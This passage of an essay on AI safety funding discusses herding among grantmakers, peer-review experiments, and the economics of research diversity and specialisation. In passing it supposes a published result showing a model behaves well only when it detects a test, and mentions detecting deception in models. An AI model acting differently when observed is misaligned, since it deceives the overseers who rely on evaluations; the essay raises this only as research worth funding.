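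The eleven-funder example also leaves out diminishing returns, which make grants to the same area strategic substitutes: each is worth less as other funders add theirs. The third funder thought B had a 57 per cent chance of being better and A had 43 per cent. With logarithmic returns, it would follow its own signal and choose A if B already had about a third more money than A. A funder that takes neglectedness seriously therefore has some protection against cascades, provided it cares about the total good done and not just about picking the better area.

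The reputational model fits employees better than donors. A programme officer may later want a job at another funder, and in a field this small the people who hire will know which grants the officer recommended. Jaan Tallinn gives away his own money, so he can't be fired for a bad grant. Funders may also admire someone who finds a neglected opportunity first, so dissent may improve a person's reputation if it turns out well.

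Small funders may have a practical reason to study the largest one, Coefficient Giving. *Herd on the Street* (Froot, Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) argues that traders with short horizons may try to learn what other informed traders already know, because they profit only if others soon act on the same information. A donor who funds a project's first year is in a similar position if the project will then need a much larger grant. The donor may do better to predict Coefficient's opinion than to investigate something Coefficient will never look at.

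### Good reasons to agree

Funders may also make similar choices because they have seen the same evidence. Devenow and Welch (1996) say that herding can occur in the choice of research topics, but warn that investors who all buy "hot" stocks may be responding to the same news. If a published experiment shows that a model behaves well only when it detects a test, several funders might separately decide to spend more on evaluations. That would be sensible, but their lists of grants would look the same as if they had copied one another.

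Some research becomes more valuable as more people do it, up to a point. A security project may need a large engineering team before it produces anything usable. Interpretability researchers can share software, datasets and trained models, so one group's work reduces the work the next group has to do. An area's eleventh grant may therefore be worth more than its third, and funders who join for these reasons are responding to the area's real value.

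Replication also requires funders to support work that someone has already done. Suppose that a quarter of promising new findings are real, and that a second team would confirm 80 per cent of the real ones and 10 per cent of the false ones. A successful replication would raise confidence in a finding from 25 to 73 per cent, which could easily be worth more than another untested idea.

### How to tell copying from justified agreement

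Whether other institutions agree because of a cascade or because they reached the same view independently matters most to an institution that thinks it has an epistemic advantage. Suppose ten funders, whose signals are each right 70 per cent of the time, have chosen B, and an eleventh has a signal for A. If the ten are in a cascade, the eleventh should trust its own signal if it is right more than about 75 per cent of the time. If the ten reached their views independently, its signal would need to be right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A modest advantage in judgement therefore justifies breaking with a cascade but almost never with ten independent opinions. Both thresholds would be lower if they accounted for crowding.

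The most direct way to test whether funders are copying each other is to record each funder's ranking before it learns what the others think. In a cascade, the private rankings behind eleven identical grants would often be split about seven to four. If the private rankings agree, nobody is copying, although all the funders could still have relied on the same mistaken study or adviser. Asking funders afterwards is much less reliable, because people who have followed a crowd can usually find reasons for their choice.

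Another clue is whether separate communities with the same evidence settle on different practices. Bikhchandani and colleagues give the example of tonsillectomy, which surgeons performed on millions of children without controlled studies to support it. In England in 1938, the rate was half the national average in some regions and three times the average in others, and researchers could find no explanation except "medical opinion". AI safety funders are harder to compare because so many of them know one another.

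How institutions respond to news can also help show why they agree. Conformity from shared tools or pressure to fit in usually gets stronger as more people join, while a cascade remains fragile. If one modest negative result led most funders to leave an area, that would suggest their earlier agreement was based on little evidence. The test is imperfect because the same result might also disprove a premise they all had good reason to accept.

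### Experiments on reviewers and funders

Researchers have run few experiments on any of this. In a chapter revised in January 2026, Boudreau reviews the published randomised experiments on live peer review and describes causal research on the subject as limited. The two most relevant experiments had rather different results.

In *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues recruited 277 faculty members at seven American medical schools to review 47 real research proposals. After the reviewers scored the proposals, the experimenters showed 247 of them artificial scores attributed to other reviewers. The reviewers changed their scores 47 per cent of the time. Very highly cited reviewers did so 24 per cent less often than the rest, so a panel's final scores would give extra weight to the views of its most cited members.

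A reviewer can reasonably change a score in response to another expert's opinion, since that opinion is evidence. But a reviewer who used the other scores only as evidence should have responded equally to higher and lower ones. Reviewers instead lowered very good scores 64 per cent of the time and raised very bad ones only 24 per cent. A daring proposal that one reviewer loves and another hates would do badly under this pattern. Several panels could then end up with similar, cautious portfolios even if none knew what the others had funded.

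The best evidence on AI researchers comes from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning. In *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) selected 1,544 papers that seemed borderline and had divided their reviewers. They asked the most positive reviewer to open the discussion for about half the papers, chosen at random, and the most negative reviewer to open it for the rest. The requests worked fairly well. The most positive reviewer opened 53 per cent of discussions in the first group and 9 per cent in the second.

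The conference accepted 21 per cent of papers with a positive opener and 25 per cent of papers with a negative opener. If reviewers had herded behind the opening speaker, the first rate would have been higher. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.122), and the 95 per cent confidence interval extended only one percentage point in favour of positive openers, so any herding effect was probably small.

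However, these reviewers had already written their own assessments and could read one another's arguments, so their situation was much closer to the majority vote on all eleven signals than to a line of funders who see only each other's choices. Reviewers' scores also moved closer together during discussion, whoever spoke first. This agreement may not mean greater accuracy. Stelmakh and colleagues cite an earlier study of medical care in which pairs of reviewers agreed more with each other after talking, but no more with reviewers in other pairs.

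There seems to be no comparable experiment on AI safety funders, so there is no direct evidence that they herd, and the circumstantial evidence is ambiguous. Dan Hendrycks has complained that trainees and grantmakers followed Anthropic's leaders into mechanistic interpretability, which would be fashion leadership. But he is a critic of that research, and they may all have chosen it because they believed it was promising. Several funders kept seeking interpretability proposals after Google DeepMind's cutbacks, although in a simple cascade, bad news from such a prominent source should have made them hesitate. They may have had good reasons to continue, or they may have found it hard to leave because the researchers, tools and training programmes were already in place.

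## How much variety should the field as a whole have?

A research field could have too little variety even if no funder copied another. Each researcher wants to be the one who solves a problem, while everyone else just wants it solved. Dasgupta and Maskin argued in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (1987) that this difference leads competing researchers to choose approaches that are too similar.

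### Why competitors choose similar approaches

In their model, two teams work on the same problem and each chooses an approach. The results have values x₁ and x₂. Society uses only the better one, so it gains max(x₁, x₂). The first team earns x₁ if it wins and nothing if it loses. Society's gain can also take this form:

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

The first team's choice doesn't affect how well the second team does, so the first team adds only the margin by which it beats the second. But its prize is the whole of x₁, which is far more than it adds when that margin is narrow.

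For example, suppose two teams use the same standard approach, which has a 40 per cent chance of working. They succeed or fail together, and split a $100 million prize if they both succeed, so each expects $20 million. If one team switched to an unrelated approach with a 20 per cent chance, the chance that somebody solves the problem would rise from 40 to 52 per cent. But the team that switched would expect only $16 million, while its rival would expect $36 million because it would often win alone. The team would expect more money by switching only if the unrelated approach had more than a 25 per cent chance of working, even though society would gain from any chance above zero.

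Competitors don't avoid variety for its own sake. If the unrelated approach also had a 40 per cent chance, the team would expect $32 million from it and would switch. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found that neither firms nor society has any preference about correlation as such. Dasgupta and Maskin get their result by assuming that unusual approaches cost more or are less likely to succeed. That assumption seems realistic for AI safety, where an unfamiliar method may need new software and people willing to learn it.

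Dasgupta and Maskin call their conclusion tentative. They hold the number of teams fixed and set aside the value of confirming a result. They also warn that simultaneous discoveries don't prove a field has too much duplication, since any sensible set of parallel projects will produce some. Their model fits researchers better than philanthropists, who mostly aren't racing for a prize. But philanthropists choose from the proposals researchers submit, which may already be too similar.

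### Too many people on the most rewarding problems

Competition can also distort which problems researchers choose. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021), in *On the Direction of Innovation*, consider two researchers and two problems. One researcher has, say, a 37.5 per cent chance of solving either problem, and two working on the same problem have a 50 per cent chance. If the problems are worth 2 and 1, the expected total is 1.125 if the researchers split up and 1 if both work on the better problem. But each researcher expects 0.5 from joining the other on the better problem and only 0.375 from working alone on the lesser one, so both choose the better problem.

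Time makes this worse. A valuable problem that nobody solves this year is still there next year, but a researcher who hurries to solve it first ignores its value to those who could solve it later. Once somebody solves it, everyone else working on it has to switch to another problem, which takes effort. In the simplest version of Hopenhayn and Squintani's model, the ideal number of researchers on a problem rises roughly with the square root of the problem's value, above a minimum, while the number under competition rises in proportion to the value. The most valuable problems should therefore still attract the most researchers, but fewer than they do under competition.

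The size of the loss is much less certain. When researchers can't move to a new problem after finishing one, the ideal allocation is at most about 20 per cent better than the competitive one. When they can move at a cost, Hopenhayn and Squintani estimate that competition may achieve only 28 per cent of the ideal value. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation based on patent values. They also assume that everyone knows what each problem is worth, which is far from true in AI safety.

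Hopenhayn and Squintani call a problem "hot" if it has a high expected return per researcher, so a hot problem may simply be easy. Grants can draw people towards less rewarding problems, but Hopenhayn and Squintani note that prizes and academic careers may do the opposite by encouraging everyone to chase a few high-profile breakthroughs.

### Ten teams and two approaches

How much variety is worth having depends on how the approaches are related. Imagine ten teams and two approaches to the same problem. The first has a 50 per cent chance of being viable and the second 30 per cent. Each team on a viable approach has a 30 per cent chance of success, independently of the other teams, and no team can succeed on an approach that isn't viable.

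If all ten teams use the first approach and it is viable, there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one will succeed. The overall chance of success is half that, 49 per cent. With only six teams on a viable approach, the chance that at least one succeeds is still 88 per cent, so moving the other four lowers it by just 9 percentage points. The table shows what happens if those four move to the second approach.

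| Relationship between the approaches | All ten on the first | Six on the first, four on the second |
|---|---|---|
| At most one is viable | 49% | 67% |
| Viability is independent | 49% | 57% |
| The second is viable only if the first is | 49% | 47% |

In the last row, the four teams can succeed only when the other six probably would have succeeded anyway, and every split is worse than no split. Variety therefore helps when it lowers the correlation between projects. Two methods can involve different tools and research groups but still rest on the same assumption, so a funder that backs both may be less protected than its list of grants suggests.

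Variety also requires enough teams. With three or fewer, all of them should use the first approach, even if viability is independent. A fourth team should try the second approach.

The second approach must also be likely enough to be viable. If it had only a 10 per cent chance, splitting the teams six to four would give a 48 per cent chance of success, slightly worse than not splitting them. Moving just two teams would be best, for a gain of about one percentage point. A funder that can tell an approach with a 30 per cent chance of being viable from one with a 10 per cent chance could therefore be very useful to the field, even if it can't predict which approach will work.

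### Dividing the work without a planner

Most researchers choose their own approaches, so philosophers have asked whether researchers' motives would lead them to divide the work well. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists trying to find the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-rays, or guess and build models. They all agree that X-rays are more promising, so they all use them. But only model-building would have worked, so they never find the structure.

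In a neighbouring country, the chemists care only about winning a prize, and some turn to model-building because fewer people would share the credit if it worked. The ten-team example gives a similar result when viability is independent and each successful team has an equal chance of the prize. If all ten teams use the first approach, each has a 4.9 per cent chance of winning, while a team that switched alone would have a 6.0 per cent chance. A second team would also gain by switching, but a third would not, so the teams end up divided eight to two. This split gives a 55 per cent chance that somebody succeeds, compared with 49 per cent if all the teams choose the more promising approach and 57 per cent under the best split, which is six to four. As in Dasgupta and Maskin's model, competition produces some variety, but less than would be best.

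In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, Strevens (2003) defends the priority rule, which gives all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He argues that in some situations the rule is especially good at spreading effort efficiently among research programmes. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) objects that this defence assumes the discoveries will replicate, and uses evidence about failed replications to argue that the rule discourages researchers from checking one another's work. The objection is particularly serious for AI safety, where researchers often disagree about what would count as a success. If a team can get the credit for a result that only looks right, the field may accept a wrong answer and stop working on the problem.

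Self-interest also works badly when an approach needs many people before it produces much. In another version of Kitcher's model, the chance of success rises slowly at first as researchers join, then quickly, then slowly again. If an approach needs fifty researchers to reach its full potential, one researcher achieves about 0.1 per cent of it, ten achieve 10 per cent and twenty-five achieve half. No one has a reason to be the first to switch, so a large community can get stuck on a single approach. Kitcher's remedy is a laboratory director who can move a whole group at once.

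A large funder can do the same. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution pays for a whole organisation, whose researchers might achieve together what they could not if each switched approach alone. This is an argument for having some large funders in the field, although such a funder could also move fifty people to a bad approach.

### Simulated explorers

In Kitcher's model, scientists know how promising each approach is. Weisberg and Muldoon dropped that assumption in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009). They simulated scientists exploring a grid of 10,201 possible approaches to a topic. Each approach has a height, which represents the significance of what it would reveal, and the grid is mostly flat, with two hills. The scientists start on flat ground and learn an approach's height only when they or others try it.

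Weisberg and Muldoon compared three kinds of scientist. "Controls" move towards more significant results and ignore everyone else. "Followers" prefer neighbouring approaches that somebody has already tried, if those approaches are better than their own. "Mavericks" prefer neighbouring approaches that nobody has tried.

| Scientists | Runs in which ten of them found both peaks | Average steps in successful runs | Share of the hills that 400 of them explored |
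|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 6,075 | 24% in 500 steps |
| Followers | 0% | none succeeded | 17% in 1,000 steps |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 | 90% in 200 steps |

Followers often walked in circles along one another's trails. Adding ten mavericks to 400 followers raised the share of the hills they explored from 17 to 28 per cent, partly because the mavericks opened paths that followers could use.

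The set-up favours novelty, so the results support it less strongly than they appear to. The last column counts each approach only once, which gives an advantage to scientists who avoid repetition. Research costs nothing in the model, and every visit reveals an approach's significance without error, so nobody needs to check anything. Mavericks alone did best in the simulations, and Weisberg and Muldoon recommend a mixture of many followers and a few mavericks only after adding the assumption that mavericks cost more.

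Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, dispute even the simpler claim. They argue that deliberately seeking novelty need not be the best way to search, and that Weisberg and Muldoon's conclusions about dividing the work resulted from errors. Thoma (2014), in *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, is more sympathetic to the general idea. In her model, "explorers" look for new approaches and "extractors" develop approaches close to existing ones. Mixing the two helps if scientists can move to more distant approaches, but not if they can only move to a neighbouring one, as in Weisberg and Muldoon's model.

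Whether a field needs mavericks may therefore depend on how easily its researchers can change direction. An interpretability researcher can probably learn a neighbouring technique in weeks, but may need years to do original work in learning theory. The simulations can't show what share of AI safety researchers should be mavericks, because nobody has mapped the real landscape.

### Keeping an idea alive long enough

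A new line of research can be worth starting even when its first project is a poor bet. Mandler (2011), in *Maximizing the value of science*, notes that researchers can abandon a new field if it disappoints and build on it if it succeeds. The benefit of a success goes mostly to those who come later, so scientists who each choose the project with the highest expected value will tend to stay in existing fields. This can happen even if they all have the same information, so it is a different problem from an information cascade.

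Suppose ten researchers each do one project in turn. A project in the existing field is worth 1. The first project in a new field is worth 0, but it reveals whether later projects there are worth 3 or 0, which are equally likely. If everyone stays in the existing field, the total is 10. If the first researcher explores and the other nine go wherever the work is better, the total is 27 or 9, for an average of 18. But the explorer gives up a project worth 1 for one worth 0, so nobody wants to go first. A funder can solve this by paying for the exploratory project and counting the value of the later work it might lead to.

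Mandler's historical example is particle physics. By the late 1960s many physicists had given up on quantum field theory in favour of the "bootstrap model", centred on the west coast of the United States. A group in the Soviet Union, largely cut off from that fashion, kept working on gauge fields, which later became part of the standard model. Isolation can also preserve bad ideas, and one famous success doesn't show how often it helps.

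The philosopher Kevin Zollman studied the same trade-off with simulated scientists who repeatedly choose between two methods, one slightly better than the other. Each scientist sees their own results and those of the scientists they are connected to. If everyone sees every result, a run of bad luck can lead them all to drop the better method, and they then collect no more evidence about it. Communities with fewer connections took longer to agree but were more likely to agree on the better method. Zollman concluded that a community benefits from temporary diversity, which lasts long enough for people to test both methods properly and then ends.

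Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor tested how far this result depended on the settings Zollman chose. They found that limiting communication helps mainly when the problem is hard, with few researchers, small samples and two methods that are nearly as good as each other. In easier cases, open communication is faster and about as reliable. Much of AI safety probably resembles the hard case, because evidence is weak and slow to arrive. But waiting is unusually harmful if AI is advancing quickly. Funders could instead keep communication open and commit money to a minority approach for several years, so that one disappointing result doesn't end it.

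The method of choosing grants matters too. Shahar Avin added a central funding body to a simulated landscape and compared peer review with selection methods that included a lottery. On large landscapes, the methods with some random selection did significantly better, plausibly because reviewers can judge approaches near existing work but know little about distant ones, so they keep funding the nearby ones. Lotteries help only to the extent that reviewers can't tell good distant proposals from bad ones. A funder with an epistemic advantage in an unexplored area should do better than chance there.

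### Spreading risk across grants

Harry Markowitz's theory of investment gives a different reason for variety. An investor can reduce risk by holding several shares, because some may do well when others do badly. The less correlated their returns are, the more the risk falls. *Combining portfolios of risky research projects within a science of science funding* (Buzzacchi, 2022) applies this to agencies that award research grants. These agencies usually score proposals one at a time and fund them in order of score until the money runs out, which ignores the correlation between projects.

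In Buzzacchi's example, an agency considers three projects of equal cost. A has an expected return of 1.00 and B has 0.95. They use similar methods, and their results have a correlation of 0.9. C uses a different method and has an expected return of 0.70. Its results are uncorrelated with B's and have a correlation of 0.3 with A's. The standard deviation measures how widely the return could vary.

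| Projects funded | Average expected return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.98 | 0.27 |
| A and C | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| B and C | 0.83 | 0.17 |

In Buzzacchi's example, an agency that ranks three proposals by score will fund A and B. A risk-averse agency prefers B and C, which lowers the expected return by 15 per cent and the standard deviation by 38 per cent. The proposal it drops, A, has the highest expected return and the highest risk of the three. Buzzacchi therefore rejects the common claim that treating grants as a portfolio will necessarily lead agencies to fund bolder research.

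This would be hard to put into practice, because reviewers would have to read all the proposals together and estimate how strongly their results were correlated. Buzzacchi suggests looking for shared methods, facilities and background knowledge, and for researchers who belong to the same community. By that last test, AI safety projects may be more correlated than they seem, because many of the field's researchers share offices and friends. An applicant might also reasonably feel cheated if a weaker proposal won because it was less like the others.

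The financial comparison also has limits. Many research projects achieve nothing and a few achieve a great deal, but standard deviation counts unexpected success as a risk just as much as unexpected failure. For such projects, Buzzacchi thinks it may work better to give many of them a small amount, then expand the ones that go well. This keeps most of the possible gains while limiting the money lost on failures. It works less well for research that shows no useful signs of progress until it is nearly finished.

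### What a funder of expected good should care about

Many AI safety philanthropies aim to do as much good as possible on average. Such a funder has no reason to make Markowitz's trade, because funding B and C narrows the range of outcomes but lowers the average. It should care about correlation only when it changes the average. Whether it does depends on how the projects' results combine.

Suppose two projects each have a 30 per cent chance of success, and 1,000 lives depend on each problem they address. The table shows the expected number of lives saved.

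| How the projects combine | Independent | Perfectly correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Each solves a different problem | 600 | 600 |
| Either can solve the same problem | 510 | 300 |
| Both must succeed to solve the problem | 90 | 300 |

In the first row, correlation does not affect the average, although it would matter to a funder that wanted to be sure of saving somebody. In the second row, one good result is enough, as in the ten-team example and Dasgupta and Maskin's model. The same is true of a set of safeguards when any one of them could prevent a disaster. In these cases, variety is valuable even to a funder that is indifferent to risk.

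The advice in the third row is the opposite. A method for detecting deception in a model may be of little use without a method for correcting it. If both are necessary, it is better for them to rest on the same assumption, so that they work in the same circumstances. A funder that chose a different assumption for each method would make it less likely that both worked at the same time. It would do better to fund two complete pairs of methods, each pair resting on its own assumption.

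A funder trying to maximize expected good has other reasons to diversify. Returns diminish as an area becomes crowded, and a small grant in a new area may show whether a larger one is worthwhile. All these reasons concern the total amount of research in the field, whoever pays for it. Buzzacchi makes the same point about risk, arguing that when research is a public good, it doesn't matter whether one agency funds both B and C or two agencies fund one each.

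A small foundation can therefore put all its money into theory without making the field less varied, and may well make it more varied. Coefficient Giving is too large to rely on other funders to provide variety, because any assumption shared by all its grants would underlie about half of the field's philanthropic funding.

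## When should one institution concentrate on what it knows best?

A small foundation that concentrates on one area won't narrow the field, but it might still do more good elsewhere. A simplified grant round gives an idea of how much its better judgement in a familiar area is worth.

### Choosing from ten proposals

Suppose a foundation can fund one of twenty proposals, ten in theory and ten in empirical work. In both areas the proposals' true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so about two thirds of them lie within 1 of the average. The foundation's staff know theory well, and their ratings of theory proposals have a correlation of 0.6 with true value, compared with 0.2 for empirical proposals. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect ratings, and 0 would mean ratings no better than chance.

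The highest of ten ratings is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The proposal that earns it is usually less exceptional than it looks, because a favourable error probably helped it to the top (the optimizer's curse). The expected gain over a random choice is therefore only part of the rating's lead:

expected gain = 1.54 × correlation

That comes to 0.92 in theory and 0.31 in empirical work. The foundation should choose theory unless the average empirical proposal is better than the average theory proposal by more than about 0.6.

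Good judgement can make up for a shortage of proposals. The foundation would gain 0.34 from choosing between only two theory proposals, slightly more than it gets from choosing among ten empirical ones. But judgement is worth less to a funder that can afford most of the proposals it receives.

| Proposals funded out of ten | Gain per grant, theory | Gain per grant, empirical work | Lead that empirical work needs |
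|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If AI safety budgets grow faster than the supply of fundable proposals, knowing better than other funders which proposals to choose will matter less than it does now. Funders would then gain more by finding or creating new projects, which may take a different kind of knowledge.

### When the familiar area is crowded

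The example so far gives both areas the same funding. The decision is easier if the area the foundation knows best gets less funding, because that area is less crowded and the foundation's judgement is better there. A foundation whose staff are experts in a popular area has a harder decision.

Crowding reduces the value of the whole grant, so the answer depends on the average quality of proposals as well as how much they vary. The last two columns of the table show how many times as much money the familiar area can already have before the unfamiliar area becomes the better choice. One column assumes logarithmic returns, and the other assumes the gentler curve that Open Philanthropy used for GiveWell.

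| Value of an average proposal | Best pick, familiar area | Best pick, unfamiliar area | Break-even, logarithmic | Break-even, gentler curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.42 | 0.81 | 1.8 times | 4.5 times |
| 1 | 1.92 | 1.31 | 1.5 times | 2.8 times |
| 2 | 2.92 | 2.31 | 1.3 times | 1.9 times |
| 5 | 5.92 | 5.31 | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |

In the bottom row, most proposals are about equally good, so a little crowding cancels the advantage of choosing well. In the top row, proposals vary a great deal compared with their average, so it is worth accepting a more crowded area to choose well. Research is probably closer to the top row, since many projects achieve little and a few achieve a lot.

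Even so, all of these figures are far below 16, the ratio of empirical to theoretical funding in the earlier example ($160 million to $10 million). If the two areas were otherwise equal, experts in the empirical area should give to theory, even though they can't judge theoretical work well. They might do better still by finding a neglected part of the field they know.

### How knowledge and investment reinforce each other

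The foundation can also make its judgements more accurate, by hiring another mathematician to judge theory even better or an experimentalist to improve where it is weak. Investors face a similar choice about which companies to research. Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp (2009), in *Information Acquisition and Under-Diversification*, worked out when investors should specialise.

Their investor first decides how much to find out about each asset, then receives the information and buys, and finally collects the payoffs. The prior variance measures the investor's uncertainty about a payoff before doing any research. The signal variance measures how far the research is likely to be wrong. Combining them leaves the posterior variance, which is the uncertainty that remains:

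posterior variance = 1 / (1/prior variance + 1/signal variance)

In the ten-proposal example, the prior variance is 1. For theoretical proposals, the foundation's correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a signal variance of 1.78 and leaves a posterior variance of 0.64. For empirical proposals, its correlation of 0.2 corresponds to a signal variance of 24 and leaves 0.96, so its opinion removes only 4 per cent of the uncertainty. A signal's precision is the reciprocal of its variance, and the precisions of independent signals add up, so the foundation would need 13 or 14 independent opinions with a correlation of 0.2 to judge an empirical proposal as well as it judges a theoretical one.

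The investor then decides how many shares to buy:

shares held = (expected payoff − cost) / (risk aversion × posterior variance)

Halving an asset's posterior variance doubles the investor's average holding of it, provided the asset looked profitable to begin with. A fact about a company is also worth twice as much to someone who will own 200 shares as to someone who will own 100. Investors therefore want to study the assets they expect to hold, which in turn makes them want to hold more of those assets.

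### When investors specialise and when they don't

This feedback doesn't always lead to specialisation. Whether it does depends partly on what limits the investor's learning. Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp compare two kinds of limit. With an additive limit, research is like collecting a fixed number of independent, noisy estimates, divided among the assets, each of which adds the same amount of precision. With a limit based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory, each step of research removes a given proportion of the remaining uncertainty. An additive limit favours research on unfamiliar assets, because a fixed amount of precision makes the most difference where the investor has little.

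Whether to specialise also depends on the investor's attitude to risk. Suppose two assets look equally attractive and each has a prior variance of 1. An entropy limit of 4 allows the investor to divide one variance by 4, or both by 2. Investors with mean-variance preferences care about the mean and variance of their wealth, as assessed when they invest. For them, the value of a research plan rises with the sum of the factors by which it divides the two variances. Studying one asset gives 4 + 1 = 5 and studying both gives 2 + 2 = 4, so they specialise.

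Other investors have constant absolute risk aversion, which means they would accept the same dollar gambles whether rich or poor. They care about the product of the factors, which is 4 under both plans, so they have no preference. If the limit is additive and allows 3 extra units of precision, they can have factors of 4 and 1, or 2.5 and 2.5. The products are 4 and 6.25, so they study both assets.

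| Investor's preferences | Limit on learning | What the investor studies |
|---|---|---|
| Constant absolute risk aversion | Additive | The most uncertain assets, usually several |
| Constant absolute risk aversion | Entropy | Any mixture, with no preference |
| Mean-variance | Entropy | One asset |
| Constant relative risk aversion | Entropy | One asset |

People with constant relative risk aversion accept the same percentage gambles at any level of wealth. When they discover something profitable, they expect to be richer and so are willing to bet more, which makes specialised research more attractive. Mean-variance investors specialise because they like to resolve uncertainty early and are less averse to the risk of learning something useless than to the risk of a bad payoff. A person's overall level of risk aversion does not by itself determine whether they specialise.

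Investors who specialise study the asset with the highest squared Sharpe ratio, which is its squared expected excess return divided by its prior variance. This tends to be an asset that already looks profitable and that they understand fairly well. Their portfolio has a diversified part, which they would hold without doing any research, and a concentrated part that depends on what they studied. For example, an investor might hold one share in each of ten identical companies without doing any research. If they study one company and cut its variance to a quarter, they will on average hold four shares in that company and one in each of the others.

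Real portfolios often combine diversified funds with a few individual shares. Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp also cite research in which investors with concentrated portfolios outperformed diversified ones by up to 3 per cent a year, and mutual funds that concentrated on fewer industries beat the rest by 1.1 per cent. The theory predicts this, but these comparisons don't show that an ordinary investor would do better by concentrating.

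### Should a funder deepen its knowledge or broaden it?

The table of preferences doesn't apply directly to a funder that wants to do as much good as possible on average. Such a funder has no risk aversion, so under the share formula it would bet without limit on the asset with the best expected return. In grantmaking, crowding limits how far the funder should concentrate. The feedback between learning and giving still applies, because better judgement is worth more in an area where the funder makes more grants.

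Suppose a new funder will fund one proposal from two equally good areas, each with ten proposals, and knows nothing about either area. It has a fixed amount of research effort, which makes its ratings more precise at a constant rate. If it studies only one area, its ratings there reach a correlation of 0.6 with the proposals' true value, and it expects to gain 0.92. If it splits its effort evenly between the two areas, the correlation is only 0.47 in each. It can pick the best of twenty proposals instead of ten, but it expects to gain only 0.87.

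A small team does better to specialise, but a large one should study a second area because it has so little left to learn about its first. For example, a funder that could reach 0.9 by studying one area could instead reach 0.83 in both, which would raise its gain from 1.38 to 1.54. Learning the vocabulary and meeting the people in a new area would take extra effort, so somewhat larger teams would also have reason to specialise.

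Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp used the same feedback to explain home bias, the tendency of investors to hold too many shares from their own country. Valchev (2017), in *Information Acquisition and Portfolio Bias in a Dynamic World*, measured this bias in 52 countries from 1990 to 2015. On average, investors held only 20 per cent of the foreign shares they would have held if their portfolios had matched the world market. Investors know more about companies at home, but this had seemed too weak an explanation, because they could easily remove the bias by learning about foreign companies.

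In *Information Immobility and the Home Bias Puzzle*, Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp argued that investors who could research foreign shares would choose not to. Investors who know slightly more about domestic shares expect to hold more of them, so they research those shares further and increase their advantage. In a 2008 draft of another paper, they called this strategy deepening knowledge, as opposed to broadening it. A foundation with three mathematicians might likewise hire a fourth to build on what it already knows.

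Economists have other explanations for home bias, including a preference for the familiar. Mathematicians on a foundation's staff might also want to hire another mathematician because they enjoy the company of other mathematicians. It would be hard for an outsider to tell whether a foundation is deepening a real advantage or is stuck in a habit, because it would make much the same hires and grants in either case.

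The case for complete specialisation also assumes that the more an investor learns, the more rewarding further learning becomes. *Human Capital Endogenous Information Acquisition and Home Bias in Financial Markets*, which offers a rival explanation of home bias, identifies this assumption in Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp's work. Valchev finds that the assumption fails in a market that lasts for many periods. The price investors will sell at depends partly on what other people come to believe, which research today can't fully reveal. As investors learn more about an asset, this unlearnable part makes up more of the remaining risk, so further research becomes less useful.

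Investors should therefore specialise while information is scarce and diversify once it is plentiful. Home bias fell from 1990 to 2015, as information technology improved. Foreign holdings rose from about a tenth of the expected level to about a third, and the bias fell faster in countries where information technology grew faster. By the same reasoning, AI tools that made unfamiliar research easy to assess would weaken the case for funders to specialise.

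The value of an AI safety proposal depends partly on things nobody can fully know today, such as which alignment problems the AI systems of 2030 will have. If such unknowns accounted for 64 per cent of the variance in the proposals' value, no amount of expertise could raise the correlation between ratings and value above 0.6. A foundation already close to that limit would gain little from a fourth mathematician.

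### What happens when others learn too

In the simplest version of Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp's model, one investor's choices don't affect prices. Their 2008 technical appendix adds many investors who trade with one another. When more of them study an asset, its price follows its true value more closely, which leaves fewer pricing errors to exploit. The average investor also sees less risk in holding the asset and will pay more for it, so its expected return falls. Each investor therefore gains less from studying an asset when others study it too, which makes learning a strategic substitute, like grants to the same area.

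Identical investors can end up studying different risks. When they have little capacity for research, they all study the most rewarding risk. As their capacity grows, the reward for studying it falls to the level of the next best, and some of them switch. With still more capacity, they divide among three risks, and so on. Information theorists call this water-filling. Each investor still specialises in one risk, although the market as a whole studies many.

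If each grant went where it would do the most good, the best research area would receive all the first grants, until its marginal value fell to that of the second best. The next average grant would then do equal good in every funded area, so even a small epistemic advantage would be enough to decide where an institution should work. When funding is badly out of balance, crowding can matter much more than what each institution knows. Following epistemic advantage therefore works best after funders have corrected the field's largest gaps.

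The substitution result doesn't always hold. Van Nieuwerburgh and Veldkamp mention a model by Barlevy and Veronesi in which pricing errors grow as more investors become informed, because the noise in prices takes a different form. Research funders may also benefit when another funder knows the same field. A second funder that understands theory can check the first one's judgement or take over a project that has outgrown the first.

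### How much to stake on an insight

Jack Treynor and Fischer Black proposed a rule in 1973 for investors who think they know something about a few shares and nothing special about the rest. Kane and Marcus (1986), in *The Valuation of Security Analysis*, describe it as a two-part strategy. The investor keeps most of the market in an index fund and adds an active portfolio of the shares that analysts have studied. Each active position depends on alpha, the return that the analyst expects beyond what the share's exposure to the market would justify, and on residual variance, the risk that has nothing to do with the market:

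active position ∝ alpha / residual variance

If one share has an alpha of 2 per cent and a residual standard deviation of 10 per cent, and another has an alpha of 4 per cent and a residual standard deviation of 20 per cent, the investor should put twice as much into the first. Its alpha is half as large, but its residual variance is only a quarter as large.

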